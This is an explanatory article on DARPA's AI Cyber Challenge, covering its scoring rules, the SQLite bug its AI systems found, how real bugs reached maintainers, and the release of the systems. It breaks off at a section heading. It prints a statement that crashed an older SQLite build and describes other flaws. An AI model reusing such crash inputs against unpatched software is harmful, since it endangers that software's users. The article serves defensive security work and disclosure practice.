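# How DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge disclosed the real vulnerabilities its AI systems found

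## The competition's rules and the SQLite bug of the 2024 semifinal

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for programs that find and repair software security flaws without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran it from 2023 to 2025. The programs worked on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of banking, public utilities and health care depends on such software.

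The organisers planted flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, in copies of real projects, so they knew in advance what there was to find. These flaws existed only in the competition's copies and endangered nobody. But the programs also found real vulnerabilities in the projects' own code, which somebody then had to report to the project. The first was a crash in the database engine SQLite, in August 2024.

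### Finding a flaw and proving it

The competition's term for a competing program is cyber reasoning system (CRS). A CRS searches a project's source code for flaws, produces evidence that they exist and writes patches, which are small code changes that remove the flaws. The systems in AIxCC combined large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, with older tools for analysing programs.

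The standard older tool is fuzzing, running a program on very many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. A modern fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code, alters them slightly and tries again. Many projects are libraries that do nothing until another program calls them, so fuzzing them requires a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of the project. A fuzzer can only find flaws that its harness can reach. Sanitizers are checks built into the tested program that stop it as soon as it misuses memory. Without them, a program can read past the end of a buffer and keep running without failing.

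In AIxCC, a discovery counted only if it came with a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that makes the program misbehave. This requirement surprised Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities. They had planned to have LLMs read code and point out suspicious passages, and had to turn back towards fuzzing when they learned what a PoV was. The organisers' sample flaw, in the Linux kernel's code for a network protocol called TIPC, illustrates the difficulty. A researcher had found it by searching the source for a risky pattern, but triggering it requires setting up TIPC and then sending a message containing a carefully chosen wrong length.

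A PoV proves that the program fails, but whether the failure matters depends on the project's threat model, its statement of which failures it treats as security problems. In an open-source project, the maintainer looks after the project and decides what enters its code. The maintainer also triages reported bugs, which means checking whether each one is real, new and a security problem.

### What normally happens to a real flaw

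In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes once a fix exists or a deadline passes. This is the usual compromise between publishing at once, which reveals the flaw to attackers before a fix exists, and telling only the maintainer, who may never fix it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines the term more broadly, as gathering information from finders and coordinating how the affected parties share it.

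Disclosure deadlines vary. CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports between finders and vendors, publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changing a standard. The policy explains that CERT/CC sets a deadline because finders who see no responsible way to publish often go public on their own to pressure the vendor to act.

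Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team withholds the details for another 30 days so that users can install it. Willis (2025) announced an addition to this policy in July 2025. The team now publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of a report, but gives no technical details. The aim is to alert companies that build on the affected software and are often slow to pass its fixes on. The 90 days still applied in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with deadlines of 28 January.

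### The two rounds

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition by some of its participants and organisers, reports that 42 teams competed for places in the final. The semifinal ended in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. DARPA ran nearly 40 systems on identical copies of five projects: the automation server Jenkins, the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, SQLite3, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from files (DARPA, 2024). Together the systems found 22 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them, 11 in C projects and four in Java projects. They found at least one vulnerability in every project and patched at least one in four of the five. The seven best teams each received $2 million and a place in the final, on condition that they later release their systems as open source.

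The organisers wanted patches more than discoveries from the start. Trail of Bits, a security company that entered the competition, noted in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) that the draft rules rewarded patching heavily so that teams would not just hunt for bugs. After the semifinal, Trail of Bits (2024) wrote that a patch was worth roughly three times as much as a discovery. A patch had to stop the crash and leave the program working, which the organisers checked partly with tests the teams could not see. One of Team Atlanta's patches stopped the crash and passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones.

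The seven finalists' systems ran in 2025 for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects, without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for LLM use. Systems had 12 hours for challenges that covered a whole project and six hours for those that covered a recent change. In the semifinal, systems could patch only flaws they had found themselves. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs of vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) pointed out that this favours patches that remove the cause of a flaw over patches that filter out one bad input.

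### What an error cost

AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) provided for four kinds of submission in the final, and Zhang and colleagues give the formulas. A PoV was worth 2 points and a patch 6. A system could earn 1 point by judging correctly whether a report from a static-analysis tool, which looks for flaws without running the code, was valid. Each of these values fell steadily with time. The organisers multiplied it by

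0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

so that a submission at the deadline earned half of what an immediate one did.

The last kind of submission was the bundle, a claim that certain findings involved the same flaw. Linking a PoV to its patch earned half their combined score. Linking the PoV to a static-analysis report added 1 point, and linking the patch to that report added 2. If any link was wrong, the whole amount became a penalty.

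Suppose a system submits a PoV immediately, for 2 points, and a patch halfway to the deadline, for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Bundling the two correctly adds (2 + 4.5) / 2 = 3.25 points, for a total of 9.75. A wrong bundle subtracts the same amount, which leaves 3.25.

Finally the organisers multiplied the total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. If half of this system's submissions were wrong, its 9.75 points would become 9.14. The fourth power makes the penalty very mild until accuracy is poor:

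| Accurate submissions | Share of score kept | Wrong submissions for each right one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 93.75% | 1 |
| 40% | 87.04% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 59.04% | 4 |

So a team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost about 6% of its score. A maintainer who received reports with the same error rate would spend half of their triage time on bad ones, assuming that a bad report takes as long to check as a good one. It may well take longer, since a maintainer who cannot reproduce a crash still has to work out whether the report is wrong or they made a mistake in trying to reproduce it.

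Some burdens on a maintainer did not affect a system's score. Duplicate PoVs were neutral, as were patches that stopped the crash but failed the tests of the program's other functions. A system that had found nothing in a challenge could also guess without penalty, because its score there was already zero.

The organisers chose this leniency because they wanted teams to try risky techniques, thought duplicate PoVs were useful for testing patches, and expected a project's own automatic tests to catch patches that broke something. The leniency is reasonable in a contest where the organisers' machinery checks the submissions, but it makes a high score weak evidence that a maintainer would want the system's reports.

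### A missing value in SQLite

SQLite is a database engine embedded in other programs, including the Chrome and Safari browsers. Its FTS5 module handles text search. The module's trigram tokenizer splits text into overlapping sequences of three characters. Users can set options for the tokenizer when they create a search table, writing each option as a name followed by a value, as in `case_sensitive 1`.

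The code went through the list of options two items at a time, treating one item as the name and the next as its value. It did not check that a next item existed. Given the statement

`CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');`

it looked for a value one place beyond the end of the list. SQLite had reserved enough memory for that read to stay within bounds the system permits, and had filled the memory with zeros. The code therefore picked up a zero where it expected the address of some text, tried to read the text at address zero, and crashed. Programmers call this a null-pointer dereference.

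Team Atlanta's CRS, Atlantis, found this bug during the semifinal and wrote a patch for it. No other team found a real bug. Team Atlanta had not known that SQLite would be one of the projects. *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the team's paper, concedes that human researchers might think the bug trivial. The bug earned no points because semifinal scores covered only the flaws the organisers had planted.

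The organisers, not the team, reported the bug in *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024), posted on SQLite's public user forum on 6 August 2024. The post gave two statements that caused the crash, explained the missing check and suggested rejecting any list with an odd number of items, as two of SQLite's other tokenizers already did. According to the timestamps, Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, committed a fix about 75 minutes later. The fix reached users a week after the report, in version 3.46.1, whose release notes list it as "improved robustness" (SQLite, 2024).

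Anyone could read how to crash SQLite before a fix existed, so this was not coordinated disclosure in the usual sense. But it was SQLite's ordinary procedure, as Wheeler (2024) told a security mailing list in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*. Wheeler works for the Open Source Security Foundation and was helping DARPA with the competition. SQLite prefers bug reports on its forum, but offers a private email address to people who think a bug has security implications and do not want to post it.

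Under SQLite's threat model, the bug had few, if any, security consequences. Only someone who can run SQL statements of their choice can trigger the crash. SQLite's developers argue that such a person can already exhaust the computer's memory or processor with legal statements, so the crash gives them no new power. The developers make an exception for browsers that let web pages run SQL, though those browsers confine it in a sandbox. The developers' table of recent entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, doesn't include this bug.

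The argument seems right to me for SQLite, and it makes the open report defensible. It would not justify openly reporting a bug in an image or encryption library. As SQLite's developers point out, such libraries routinely take input from strangers, while SQL normally comes from the application that uses the database.

### The machine's patch and the maintainer's

Atlantis took about 15 minutes to build the program, write its patch and test it. The patch checks whether a value is there before each read, and returns an error if not. This fixes the bug for both options that could cause the crash, preventing both the crash and the read past the end of the list.

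Stopping the crash alone would have been easier. Team Atlanta also gave the crash logs, the triggering statements and the faulty function to two general-purpose models and asked each for a patch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a test for the zero address. Its patch prevents the crash but still reads beyond the list, and works only because the memory there happens to contain zeros. This is a small example of a semantically incorrect patch, one that passes the automatic checks but leaves the flaw or changes what the program should do. GPT-4o did add a test of the list's length, but placed it after the faulty read. (Team Atlanta faults that patch for protecting only one of the two options, although in the version they printed the test comes before both.)

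Hipp's first fix made the loop stop before an unpaired item and report an error if one was left over. He made the same change in two other tokenizers with similar code. Both already rejected odd-length lists, so the extra checks did nothing, though Team Atlanta credits them to a developer's memory of where else a mistake might be. A later revision removed the extra checks and put a single parity check at the start of the trigram code, as the organisers had suggested in their post. SQLite also gained permanent tests for the problem in *fts5tokenizer2.test*, which tries invalid options on four tokenizers and checks that each attempt produces an error.

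For the trigram tokenizer, Atlantis's patch and both human versions reject the same malformed lists. The human result is tidier, and the tests protect against someone reintroducing the mistake. We can learn little more from the comparison, because the bug was confined to one short function and the code next to it already behaved correctly.

### Big Sleep looks for something worse

According to Google Project Zero, Team Atlanta's discovery inspired Google's Big Sleep team to test its LLM agent on SQLite and see whether it could find a more serious flaw. Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind outside the competition, was developing the agent to search for vulnerabilities.

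Their method was not based on Atlantis. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent each remaining change with its description. They asked the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to look for related problems that the developers might have left unfixed. The idea is that where there is one bug, there are often related ones, and that an LLM works better from a concrete starting point than from an open-ended instruction to find bugs.

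The agent found a flaw in `generate_series`, an extension that produces sequences of numbers. SQLite uses the column number −1 to stand for a table's built-in row identifier. A function in the extension did not handle this value correctly and used it to calculate a negative array position. In an ordinary build, the program would then write to memory just before the array and corrupt a memory address it was about to use, which an attacker could probably exploit. Google reported the flaw in early October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before any official release contained it, so disclosure deadlines were not a factor.

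Fuzzing had missed the bug, partly because of the harnesses. The one used by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, did not include the extension, and another contained an older version of the function without the bug. The Big Sleep team then ran a general-purpose fuzzer on the right program for 150 processor-hours, with the necessary keywords among its starting inputs, and found nothing. General-purpose fuzzers do badly on SQL because most random changes produce an invalid statement, and the team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as their agent.

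### When the reports multiplied

SQLite received the two bug reports two months apart. Both were correct, and the project dealt with each bug within hours. But noise was already a problem for the project, which had moved bug reporting to the forum because its public bug database had filled up with duplicates, misunderstandings and requests for help. LLMs made the problem worse. In September 2025, an anonymous user asked in *Topical focus of the forum* (2025) why so many posts described obscure ways to break SQLite. One of the people posting them explained that they were having an LLM read and test all of the code. Hipp asked that bugs generated with an LLM go to his private email from then on, along with fuzzing results that would never matter in practice.

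That had changed by May 2026, when the project opened a separate forum for bugs. SQLite's *About This Forum* says this is so that ordinary users don't have to wade through an "avalanche of AI-generated bug reports". The developers' CVE table now includes six entries from 2026 that they describe as unreproducible and apparently AI hallucinations.

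## The real bugs of the 2025 final and how they reached maintainers

SQLite's developers learned of the semifinal's only real bug from a public forum post. In the 2025 final, the AI systems found real bugs in ten projects, and this time outside specialists reproduced the bugs before reporting them to maintainers.

### The result

Team Atlanta won the final and $4 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Trail of Bits took second place and $3 million. Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals from the US and South Korea, took third place and $1.5 million. Carney, who managed the competition at DARPA, gave their scores as 392.8, 219.4 and 210.7 points in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

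The scores are a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how stably the systems ran. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because a challenge based on the network analyser Wireshark filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled programs. Theori also lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and would otherwise have come second.

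Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems had identified, but it is a share of all the planted flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found. The difference matters when comparing the two rounds:

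| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched, as a share of all planted flaws | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

The systems were much better at finding flaws than a year earlier, but only somewhat more likely to patch the ones they found. The comparison is rough because the projects and rules had changed. A few of the 63 flaws were real rather than synthetic, as the organisers had come across them while building the challenges and used them.

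DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But on Carney's slides, the $152 is the average cost of any scoring success, including a patch or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and LLMs, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, that DARPA counted at the time. One system alone might be cheaper, since seven systems searching the same code duplicate a lot of work. Neither figure includes the cost of having people check and report the real bugs.

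### Three counts of the real bugs

Real bugs earned no points in the semifinal, but in March 2025 DARPA (2025) announced that they would in the final. The organisers also included several challenges with no planted flaws, where systems could find only real bugs. However, 23 of the 25 real bugs listed by Zhang and colleagues came from challenges that also contained planted flaws.

Every team found at least one real bug, even Lacrosse, which finished last with 9.6 points. Team Atlanta found the most. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* reports six real bugs for the fourth-placed team.

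Sources differ on how many real bugs the systems found. On the day of the announcement, DARPA counted 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and 11 patches for them. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted 25 bugs, ten in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects, with patches for 12 of the bugs. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), gives the highest count, 27, in *Hack to the Future*. OSTIF helps open-source projects with security and managed the reporting of the bugs.

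None of these sources explains why the totals differ. DARPA's was the earliest, and Carney's slides noted that more information would follow once disclosure was complete, so later checking may have added bugs. It is also possible that people split or merged similar crashes differently. Woeste names only six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. Those six account for just ten of the bugs on Zhang and colleagues' list, which breaks down as follows:

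| Project | Purpose | Language | Real bugs | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFBox | Handles PDF files | Java | 9 | 6 stack overflows, 2 out of memory, 1 missing class |
| POI | Handles Microsoft Office files | Java | 4 | 3 out of memory, 1 stack overflow |
| HertzBeat | Monitors computer systems | Java | 1 | Out of memory |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | Converts health records | Java | 1 | Stack overflow |
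| curl | Transfers data over networks | C | 3 | Heap buffer overflow, abort, segmentation fault |
| shadowsocks-libev | Relays network traffic | C | 3 | Signed integer overflows |
| Little CMS | Manages colour in images | C | 1 | Signed integer overflow |
| Mongoose | Adds networking to devices | C | 1 | Memory leak |
| systemd | Manages services on Linux | C | 1 | Abort |
| Wireshark | Analyses network traffic | C | 1 | Stack buffer overflow |

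PDFBox and POI account for 13 of the 25 bugs. Almost all of their bugs overflow the stack or exhaust memory, as do 14 of the 25 overall. In Java, a stack overflow usually means a function has called itself too many times, for example while reading a file with thousands of nested elements. The Java runtime then stops the operation with an error. An attacker who can supply the file may be able to take a service down this way, but doesn't normally gain control of it.

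The stack buffer overflow in Wireshark is a different kind of bug despite the similar name. In a buffer overflow, such as this one or the heap buffer overflow in curl, a C program reads or writes past the end of a buffer. Attackers can sometimes use such a flaw to run their own code. But we can't tell how serious either bug was from the label alone, because it covers everything from reading one byte too many to overwriting memory with data the attacker chose.

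The systems patched 12 of the 25 real bugs they found, a smaller share than the 43 of 54 planted ones. All 11 patches DARPA counted in August were for Java projects, and the systems wrote three of them without a PoV. None of the six C bugs had a patch, although the systems had done about equally well on planted flaws in the two languages. These counts do not cover whether the patches were correct.

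### From the competition to the maintainers

In its March announcement, DARPA promised responsible disclosure of real vulnerabilities under the Linux Foundation's best practices, but did not specify whether the competitors or the organisers would contact the projects. After the final, the findings passed through several organisations in turn.

The disclosure process began with Kudu Dynamics, which helped DARPA organise the competition and held the records of what the systems had submitted. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, then brought in OSTIF to manage the reporting. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a security company with long experience of fuzzing open-source software and disclosing the bugs it finds.

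Ada Logics reproduced all 27 potential bugs on its list over several rounds of testing, with help from people on all seven teams. Woeste stresses that the aim was to confirm every bug before contacting its maintainer, because maintainers were already receiving so many poor reports.

That perfect record is less surprising than it sounds, because the competition had required a PoV for every discovery, so most of the failures on the list had already been produced at least once. Even so, specialists needed several rounds and help from the people who had built the systems, while a volunteer maintainer who receives such a crash has no specialists or system builders to call on.

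Kudu Dynamics, OSTIF and Ada Logics reported the bugs privately, usually by email or through a project's security mailing list. According to Zhang and colleagues, the three organizations sent each maintainer the PoV and advice on fixing the flaw, and withheld the details from the public until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. In several cases they attached a patch that one of the systems had written.

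Zhang and colleagues say only that this work began shortly after the August 2025 final, and they give no dates for individual reports. In 2026 they wrote that every real bug had been reported but that disclosure was still going on. We therefore cannot calculate how long any maintainer waited to hear about a bug or how long a fix took, as we could for SQLite from the public timestamps.

The organisers also held back the competition's data. According to Carney's slides, they planned to release the challenges, results and system logs in October 2025, once the maintainers had been told about the bugs. They had still not officially released the data when Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. The delay makes sense because the logs contain inputs that crash real software, but it gave only partial protection. Four of the seven systems became public on the day of the announcement, and anyone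 could run them on the same projects.

### Bugs that were already fixed

Some of the bugs were no longer in the projects' code by the time Ada Logics reproduced them. Google's OSS-Fuzz had already found another, which the project had not yet fixed. DARPA also describes a bug that maintainers found and fixed in parallel with the competition, which may be the systemd bug that Carney marks as a "replay".

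The age of the code probably contributed. The organisers had to freeze a copy of each project before they could plant flaws in it. The copies of PDFBox and POI dated from June 2025, but the systemd copy and the curl copy with the three real bugs dated from December 2024. By August, the developers of systemd and curl had had eight months to fix bugs on their own.

Woeste offers another explanation, that the teams sent their fuzzing harnesses to the projects too early. A project can keep using a harness to catch new bugs, but a harness that led a competitor's fuzzer to a bug will tend to lead the project's own fuzzer to it too. The teams submitted harnesses before triage had finished, and Woeste thinks it likely that some projects found and fixed the bugs on their own while Ada Logics was still working on them.

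This helped users because the fixes came sooner, but it wasted some of Ada Logics' work and weakened the secrecy that coordinated disclosure relies on. Open-source projects generally keep their harnesses public, so an attacker could have run the same harness and found the same flaw before the maintainer received the report. There is no sign that anyone did. A team could avoid the problem by sending the harness privately with the bug report and publishing it after the fix.

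### curl's experience as a target

In October 2025, about two months after the final, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg described in *AIxCC curl details* what the organisers had done with his project. He had to rely on a public website that gave only part of the information.

The organisers had built five challenges on curl and planted six flaws in them. Three were nearly identical null-pointer mistakes, each in the code for an invented network protocol, one of which was named "totallyfineprotocl". Another copied a line of a web server's response into a 64-byte buffer without checking that it would fit. Stenberg thought the flaws fairly straightforward and suspected that many current tools would find them, though he had not looked much at the challenges for other projects.

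He had heard that the original idea was to reintroduce real flaws from curl's past, and did not know why the organisers had dropped it. A likely reason, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that an LLM might have read about the old flaws during training. The organisers therefore wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and used old ones only as inspiration.

The fifth challenge was one of those without planted flaws, and consisted of more than 51,000 changed lines of curl's code. The website listed no vulnerabilities for it, so Stenberg wondered whether nobody had solved it or the site was wrong. The systems found no real bugs in this challenge. All three real curl bugs came from the challenge with the planted formatting flaw in curl's dictionary-lookup code.

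Stenberg ended by saying he was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans of curl. The three real bugs may already have reached the project by then, since a maintainer can receive a bug report without the full scan results. But his remark suggests that the organisers, though careful with individual bugs, left at least one prominent maintainer poorly informed about the rest of the results.

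He also guessed that the teams' real difficulty had been the number of other potential issues their tools reported, some of them wrong. ZeroPath, a newer AI tool for finding flaws, had recently given curl a list of more than 600 potential issues. The PoV requirement is probably one reason OSTIF had 27 candidates to check after the final instead of hundreds.

OSTIF also asked the projects about being targets and about the disclosure process. Woeste does not report their answers, so Stenberg's post remains the most direct account from a maintainer.

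### Real crashes that did not count

Projects did not necessarily treat a reproducible crash as a security problem. Woeste gives the example of POI, whose developers tell users in its threat model to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". Java signals that something has gone wrong with an exception. POI's developers expect damaged or malicious documents to cause exceptions, and leave the application using POI to handle them. Woeste concludes that any finding that amounted to an exception was a non-issue for the project.

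The organisers had planted a flaw in POI that let a document make the program use too much memory, and six of their flaws in PDFBox made it hang or run out of memory. Because the competition rewarded finding such flaws, the systems had little reason not to report similar ones in the projects' original code.

Some of the 27 bugs were valid and led to fixes, some were already fixed, and some fell outside a threat model, but Woeste does not give the number in each group. The figure of 27 is therefore a count of real failures, and only an upper limit on how many reports were useful to a maintainer.

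Woeste concludes that cyber reasoning systems should do some of the triage themselves, by reading a project's documentation to check which kinds of bugs it accepts as security problems. This would have caught the POI case with little effort, because the documentation contained the relevant sentence. To catch the bugs that had already been fixed, a system would also have needed to rerun its PoV on the project's current code just before reporting. It would have found the bug already known to OSS-Fuzz only by searching existing reports.

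Reading the documentation also works only if the project has written down its threat model. Woeste mentions LLM-based tools under development that would build one by tracing how data moves through a program. Such a tool could determine that an untrusted document reaches a particular function, but the maintainers would still have to decide whether a crash there is the library's fault or the application's, which is partly a matter of choice.

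## Releasing the systems and using them on live projects

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required teams to make their systems open source as a condition of competing in the final and of accepting prize money from either round. Each finalist had to publish its semifinal and final systems within two weeks of the final, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that decides which licences count as open source. Finalists also had to give DARPA a full copy of their code, which DARPA could publish if they did not.

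The requirement covered everything a team had made for the competition, including any AI models. It exempted commercial products that a system relied on and anything a team had owned before the competition opened in March 2024. Anyone can therefore copy the systems for free, but has to pay for commercial LLMs to run most of them. DARPA also gave $1 million each to a group of small businesses before the semifinal, and those businesses had to release their systems only if they reached the final.

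### What is public

Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits released their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners. Carney's slides listed planned release dates of 10 August for FuzzingBrain and 24 August for 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. Five systems had been released according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, and DARPA later confirmed that all seven had been.

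AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to both versions of every system. It also has the final's scoring software, the interface through which the systems received challenges, and SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzzing harnesses.

The data from the final was the main thing still unreleased. In March 2026, AIxCC's *Data Explorer* was still marked "Coming soon" because the organisers were processing disclosures. Until that data is out, outsiders can run the systems but cannot study the full record of what the systems did in the final.

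### Who gains from the release

Attackers can use the same programs as maintainers to find the same flaws in software. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could give attackers an advantage "if they get access to the same data". Attackers already have that access for open-source projects, because the code is public.

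DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, took the opposite view when DARPA announced the results. He argued that defenders need the tools immediately because finding and patching flaws by hand is slow and expensive. He added that adversaries are already using AI. Zhang and colleagues add that a CRS repairs flaws as well as finding them. They compare it to OSS-Fuzz, which is also open to everyone and helps defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

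The repair argument for release is weaker than it looks, because a patch protects users only after the maintainer accepts it and users install it, and an attacker needs just one flaw that is still unpatched on users' computers. A better argument is that the systems stop short of an attack. A PoV usually shows a crash, and turning a crash into control of a computer takes more work, which AIxCC did not reward. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), the systems did write exploits against each other.

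The effect of the release also depends on how much the systems add to what attackers already had. Zhang and colleagues ran many parallel copies of an ordinary fuzzer on the final's 63 planted flaws and found 34 of them under laboratory conditions. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, 14 in Java projects and eight in C projects. Those 22 are a better guide to what the release gave attackers and defenders than the 54 the systems found in total.

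Most of the direct evidence shows the systems helping defenders, and it consists of bugs that maintainers have since fixed. Neither Reese nor Zhang and colleagues point to an attack made with a released system, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since attackers seldom explain how they found a flaw.

The question of whether releasing the systems helps attackers has also become less pressing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an AI pipeline that found, exploited and patched flaws in Linux. In one run, it validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws that let a user with limited access take over the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. An attacker with a comparable model would gain little from one of the challenge's systems, built in 2025.

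### Prizes for bugs in live projects

On the day of the results, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for finalists who applied their technology to software that matters to critical infrastructure. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how the teams dealt with the projects' maintainers, who had played no part in scoring the final.

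Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams' total had reached 83 vulnerabilities when the scheme ended in March 2026. The flaws affected more than 30 projects, some of them commercial. The projects included Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million.

The payments come to exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which is surprising for a scheme with a limit per project. At $10,000 each, thirty-odd projects would total a little over $300,000. Several teams may have earned money for the same project, or DARPA may in practice have paid per vulnerability. Cybersecurity Dive does not report how many of the 83 vulnerabilities the maintainers confirmed or fixed.

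### What individual teams found

Some of the teams' own figures do make that distinction. Woeste gives these results for three of them:

| Team | Found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other software | Not given | Not given |

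Of Team Atlanta's 17 confirmed bugs, maintainers had fixed nine, and fixes for the other eight were in progress. The teams' totals may overlap with DARPA's 83, so adding them together could count some bugs twice. They may also overlap with each other, since both FuzzingBrain and 42-b3yond-6ug report bugs in the directory server OpenLDAP.

FuzzingBrain found its 62 between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by having an LLM write new harnesses and then fuzzing each target for 20 hours or more. A badly written harness can crash a sound library by calling it in a way no real program would. The team therefore checks that the harness is correct, uses the library properly, enters it at the right place, and doesn't bypass a security boundary that would protect the code in practice.

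FuzzingBrain reports a false-positive rate below 5%. That may be right, but maintainers had not confirmed 19 of the 62 bugs, almost a third. Some of the confirmed bugs are also less serious than the word "vulnerability" suggests. CUPS, the printing system used on Linux and macOS, fixed all six bugs the team reported, but judging by the function names, two were in CUPS's fuzzing code rather than the printing software.

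The maintainers of CUPS and the data-format library Apache Avro fixed bugs within days, while the maintainers of BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, had fixed none of its five by February.

### How to approach a maintainer

During the competition, the rules barred teams from sharing their methods. Afterwards, OpenSSF set up a special interest group on cyber reasoning systems, where the teams show each other the bugs they have found and discuss how projects responded. Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on AIxCC, described the early lessons on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

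FuzzingBrain sent the CUPS maintainers patches as well as bug reports, and helped extend the project's fuzzing harnesses. Diecks said the maintainers were very appreciative. OpenSSF also arranged for a Linux kernel maintainer to advise 42-b3yond-6ug, which had already had some of its kernel patches accepted.

Other projects objected when teams introduced themselves by submitting patches as pull requests, which put a proposed change straight into the queue of code waiting for review. Some found this too aggressive from a stranger with an AI system. The group suggested first opening an issue in the project's bug tracker to explain what the system found and how, give the supporting evidence, and attach the patch for the maintainers to consider.

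This is sensible advice, because it lets maintainers decide whether there is a problem before anyone asks them to review a solution. But issues and pull requests are normally public, so neither is a safe way to report a serious flaw. FuzzingBrain used a public issue to report a high-severity buffer overflow in simdutf, a text-conversion library used by Node.js, and the maintainers fixed it quickly. All five BlueZ bugs were still unfixed when FuzzingBrain listed their types and rough locations in a public summary, even though the team had reported bugs to BlueZ only in January. The organisers of the 2025 final had kept such details private for up to 90 days.

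*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a later pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. Each project still received more than 16 reports on average.

### Why the released systems were hard to run

Few maintainers could have used the systems to check their own code. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven and found that the teams had built them for the competition's Microsoft Azure cloud environment, which shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage on Azure.

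Each team had also written its own software for the same routine jobs, such as limiting LLM spending and rebuilding a project after a patch. When a cloud or LLM provider changes its service, each team has to update its own version. Because the parts of each system are tightly connected, nobody can combine one team's fuzzer with another team's patcher without rewriting one of them.

Some teams tried to make their systems easier to use. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a separate version that runs on a typical laptop, with an AI budget suited to a single project. Chin and colleagues also list standalone versions of Theori's and FuzzingBrain's systems, and a guide to running Shellphish's locally. Their March 2026 claim that all seven systems remained "largely unusable" outside the original teams was therefore too strong, and by August they had changed the claim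 to a majority of them. Upkeep was also a problem. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026), a talk for OpenSSF, classed only two of the seven released systems as active. Owners had archived two others, and the other three showed no activity.

### What OSS-CRS does

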